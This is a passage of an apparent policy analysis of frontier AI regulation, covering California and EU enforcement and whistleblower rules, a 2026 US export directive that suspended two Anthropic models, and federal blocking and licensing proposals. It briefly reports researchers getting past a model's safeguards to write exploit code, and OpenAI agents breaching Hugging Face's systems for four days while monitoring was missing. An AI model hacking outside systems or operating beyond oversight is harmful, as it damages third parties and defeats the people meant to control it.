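A company at California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours, and one with $50 billion does so in under 11 minutes. The state's fine is therefore smallest, relative to revenue, for the companies with the most capable models. The total could still be large if a court counted several violations, and a company publicly found to have lied about catastrophic risk might lose far more from lawsuits and departing customers. These amounts are also maximums, and the EU has yet to fine any provider under these rules.

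Illinois has instead tried to raise the chance of detection. Its annual outside audits, which start in 2028, should make it harder for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework unnoticed. But if a company skipped a test in February, the auditor might not find out until the following winter, after the company had replaced the model. The auditor also doesn't have to examine the model itself, whereas the Commission's experts can.

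### Whistleblowers

A regulator will learn much of what it needs to know from a company's staff, because an outsider can't tell when the company has left something out of a report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

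The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed it. The protection would probably not have covered Jacob Coxon, the pre-training researcher who resigned from Anthropic, or a contractor who tests models for biological risks. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the authorities. People outside the safety team therefore lack protection when they report a danger that is legal, which is roughly what the "right to warn" signatories had complained about in 2024.

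Widening the definition to include everyone who works on a frontier model would add little risk. A company could argue that a narrow definition limits leaks of trade secrets by people who understand only part of the situation, but the law already requires reasonable cause and protects reports to officials and managers, not to newspapers.

The EU has a wider reporting channel, which lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff with a professional connection to a provider report to the AI Office anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). EU law also protects whistleblowers against retaliation, but that protection would be hard to enforce for someone whom a US company dismissed in San Francisco, so anonymity is more useful to most frontier developers' staff.

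### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government has no dedicated power to stop an AI model, but in June it forced two off the market in one evening. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever they were.

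The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in California, for example, as exporting it to that person's country. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees too. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not verify its users' nationality that quickly.

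Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. The government had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the government to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

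Both grounds were weak. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department also said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A rule about military intelligence in a few countries is also a weak basis for a ban that included a Canadian law firm.

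On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his reasons. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what tests he had relied on, whether other models could do the same things, and whether he had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later testified that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

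The evidence remains disputed. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, but the government has not published one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the order.

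On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but did not define either condition or offer a hearing or an appeal.

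No court ruled on the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it but dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane represented Legion, which may affect the firm's criticism of the order. The power is therefore untested in court, and the government can threaten to use it again.

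That threat affects other developers. President Trump's order of 2 June kept government review of new models voluntary, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. OpenAI had already agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first.

The episode shows that a determined government can stop a commercial model within hours without an AI law, but also that an export rule is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model. If Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality, it could legally have kept selling both models to Americans, whatever the danger. The order also did not bar American staff from training or using the models internally, so a similar letter to OpenAI a month later would not have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

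Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. Brad Carson of ARI took much the same view in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, and warned against "impulse and political favoritism". Anthropic was already suing the government over a dispute about military uses of its models, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted speculation that officials had singled the company out.

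### Who could block a model under the federal proposals

Several proposals in Congress would replace this improvisation with a defined power. They differ most on who could use it and what that person would have to prove.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What they would have to show | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Development, release or internal use |
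| Senate duty-of-care draft | Federal government, details unsettled | The model is unsafe, by a standard not yet published | Release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The system has caused one of certain catastrophic incidents | Continued operation |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Not settled | Not settled | No blocking power specified |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | The model in question |

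Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) is the source for the terms of Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use almost the same test for stopping a model. The Act would let the Secretary stop it on the Secretary's own finding, while under Anthropic's draft it could keep running until the government had persuaded a judge. OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's systems for about four days, and a court might need longer than that to review the case. But Anthropic and its customers objected in June to a Secretary acting alone on secret evidence. A temporary order, expiring after about a week unless confirmed by a court, would meet most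 of both concerns.

The "imminent" requirement could be the hardest to meet. If tests showed that a model could guide a small group through making a biological weapon in a year, few people would want the model on sale, but its developer could argue that no catastrophe was imminent. A standard based on what the model can do would avoid this argument, though someone would have to define that standard first.

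Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that might let the government block certain unsafe models before release. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill might also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarising a Reuters report). By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the tests.

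Representative Ted Lieu's Kill Switch Act would apply later than the others, after a system had already caused a catastrophe. Its more useful half may be the duty to maintain a technical means of shutting a system down, because a shutdown order can't be carried out without one.

Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write standards, and government and outside testers would continuously check models against them. Her staff left enforcement for later but mentioned civil or criminal penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If officials were also given the power to block a model, they would have to prove only that it had failed a published standard, which is much easier than proving that it is about to cause a disaster.

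Other bills rely on victims rather than officials for enforcement. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, and Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. A victim such as Hugging Face could sue without waiting for a regulator. But a lawsuit comes only after the damage, and a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for it.

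Like the proposed ban on superintelligence, these proposals will probably not pass before the current Congress ends in January. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, which is an early stage in passing a bill.

### The case for and against prior approval

Under all the powers described so far, a developer can release a model unless somebody steps in. Under prior approval, or licensing, the developer would need permission first. Altman proposed something like this to the Senate in 2023, and "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in 2024, called for governments to be ready to do it.

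The best argument for prior approval is that some releases cannot be undone, so a regulator needs time to read the safety report first. The EU's rules do not guarantee that time. Prior approval also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the information, and reduces the pressure to rush, because rivals would have to wait too.

Enforcement depends heavily on staffing, because an understaffed office would either delay decisions or approve models without adequate review. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. If ten developers each submitted six models a year, and each review took five specialists four weeks, the reviews would require 1,200 weeks of work, or about 27 people working full time for 44 weeks a year. That doesn't include investigating incidents or answering complaints. The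 research group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Delay does harm even when the reviewers are good. A month's delay deprives customers of a better product and defenders of a tool that finds flaws before criminals do. The loss of Mythos 5 in June weakened the cyber defences of some US allies, according to Axios. A month's delay is still reasonable for a model with dangerous abilities, and the June executive order already lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before release.

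Reviewers would also make mistakes. Suppose 1 model in 100 is too dangerous to release, and reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly reject 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would correctly block 8, miss 2 and wrongly block about 50, so about six of every seven blocked models would be safe. This could be worth it, since wrongly delaying a model for a month does far less harm than a catastrophe, but reviewers would need to give reasons, meet deadlines and allow a quick appeal. Without these safeguards, officials could also use licensing to pressure any company that has annoyed the government.

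Approval at release would still come too late for dangers that arise during testing. Before a large training run, an inspector has no finished model to examine but could check that the test environment is closed, monitoring is on and somebody has the authority to stop the run. At OpenAI, the second check would have revealed the missing monitoring before the July breach.
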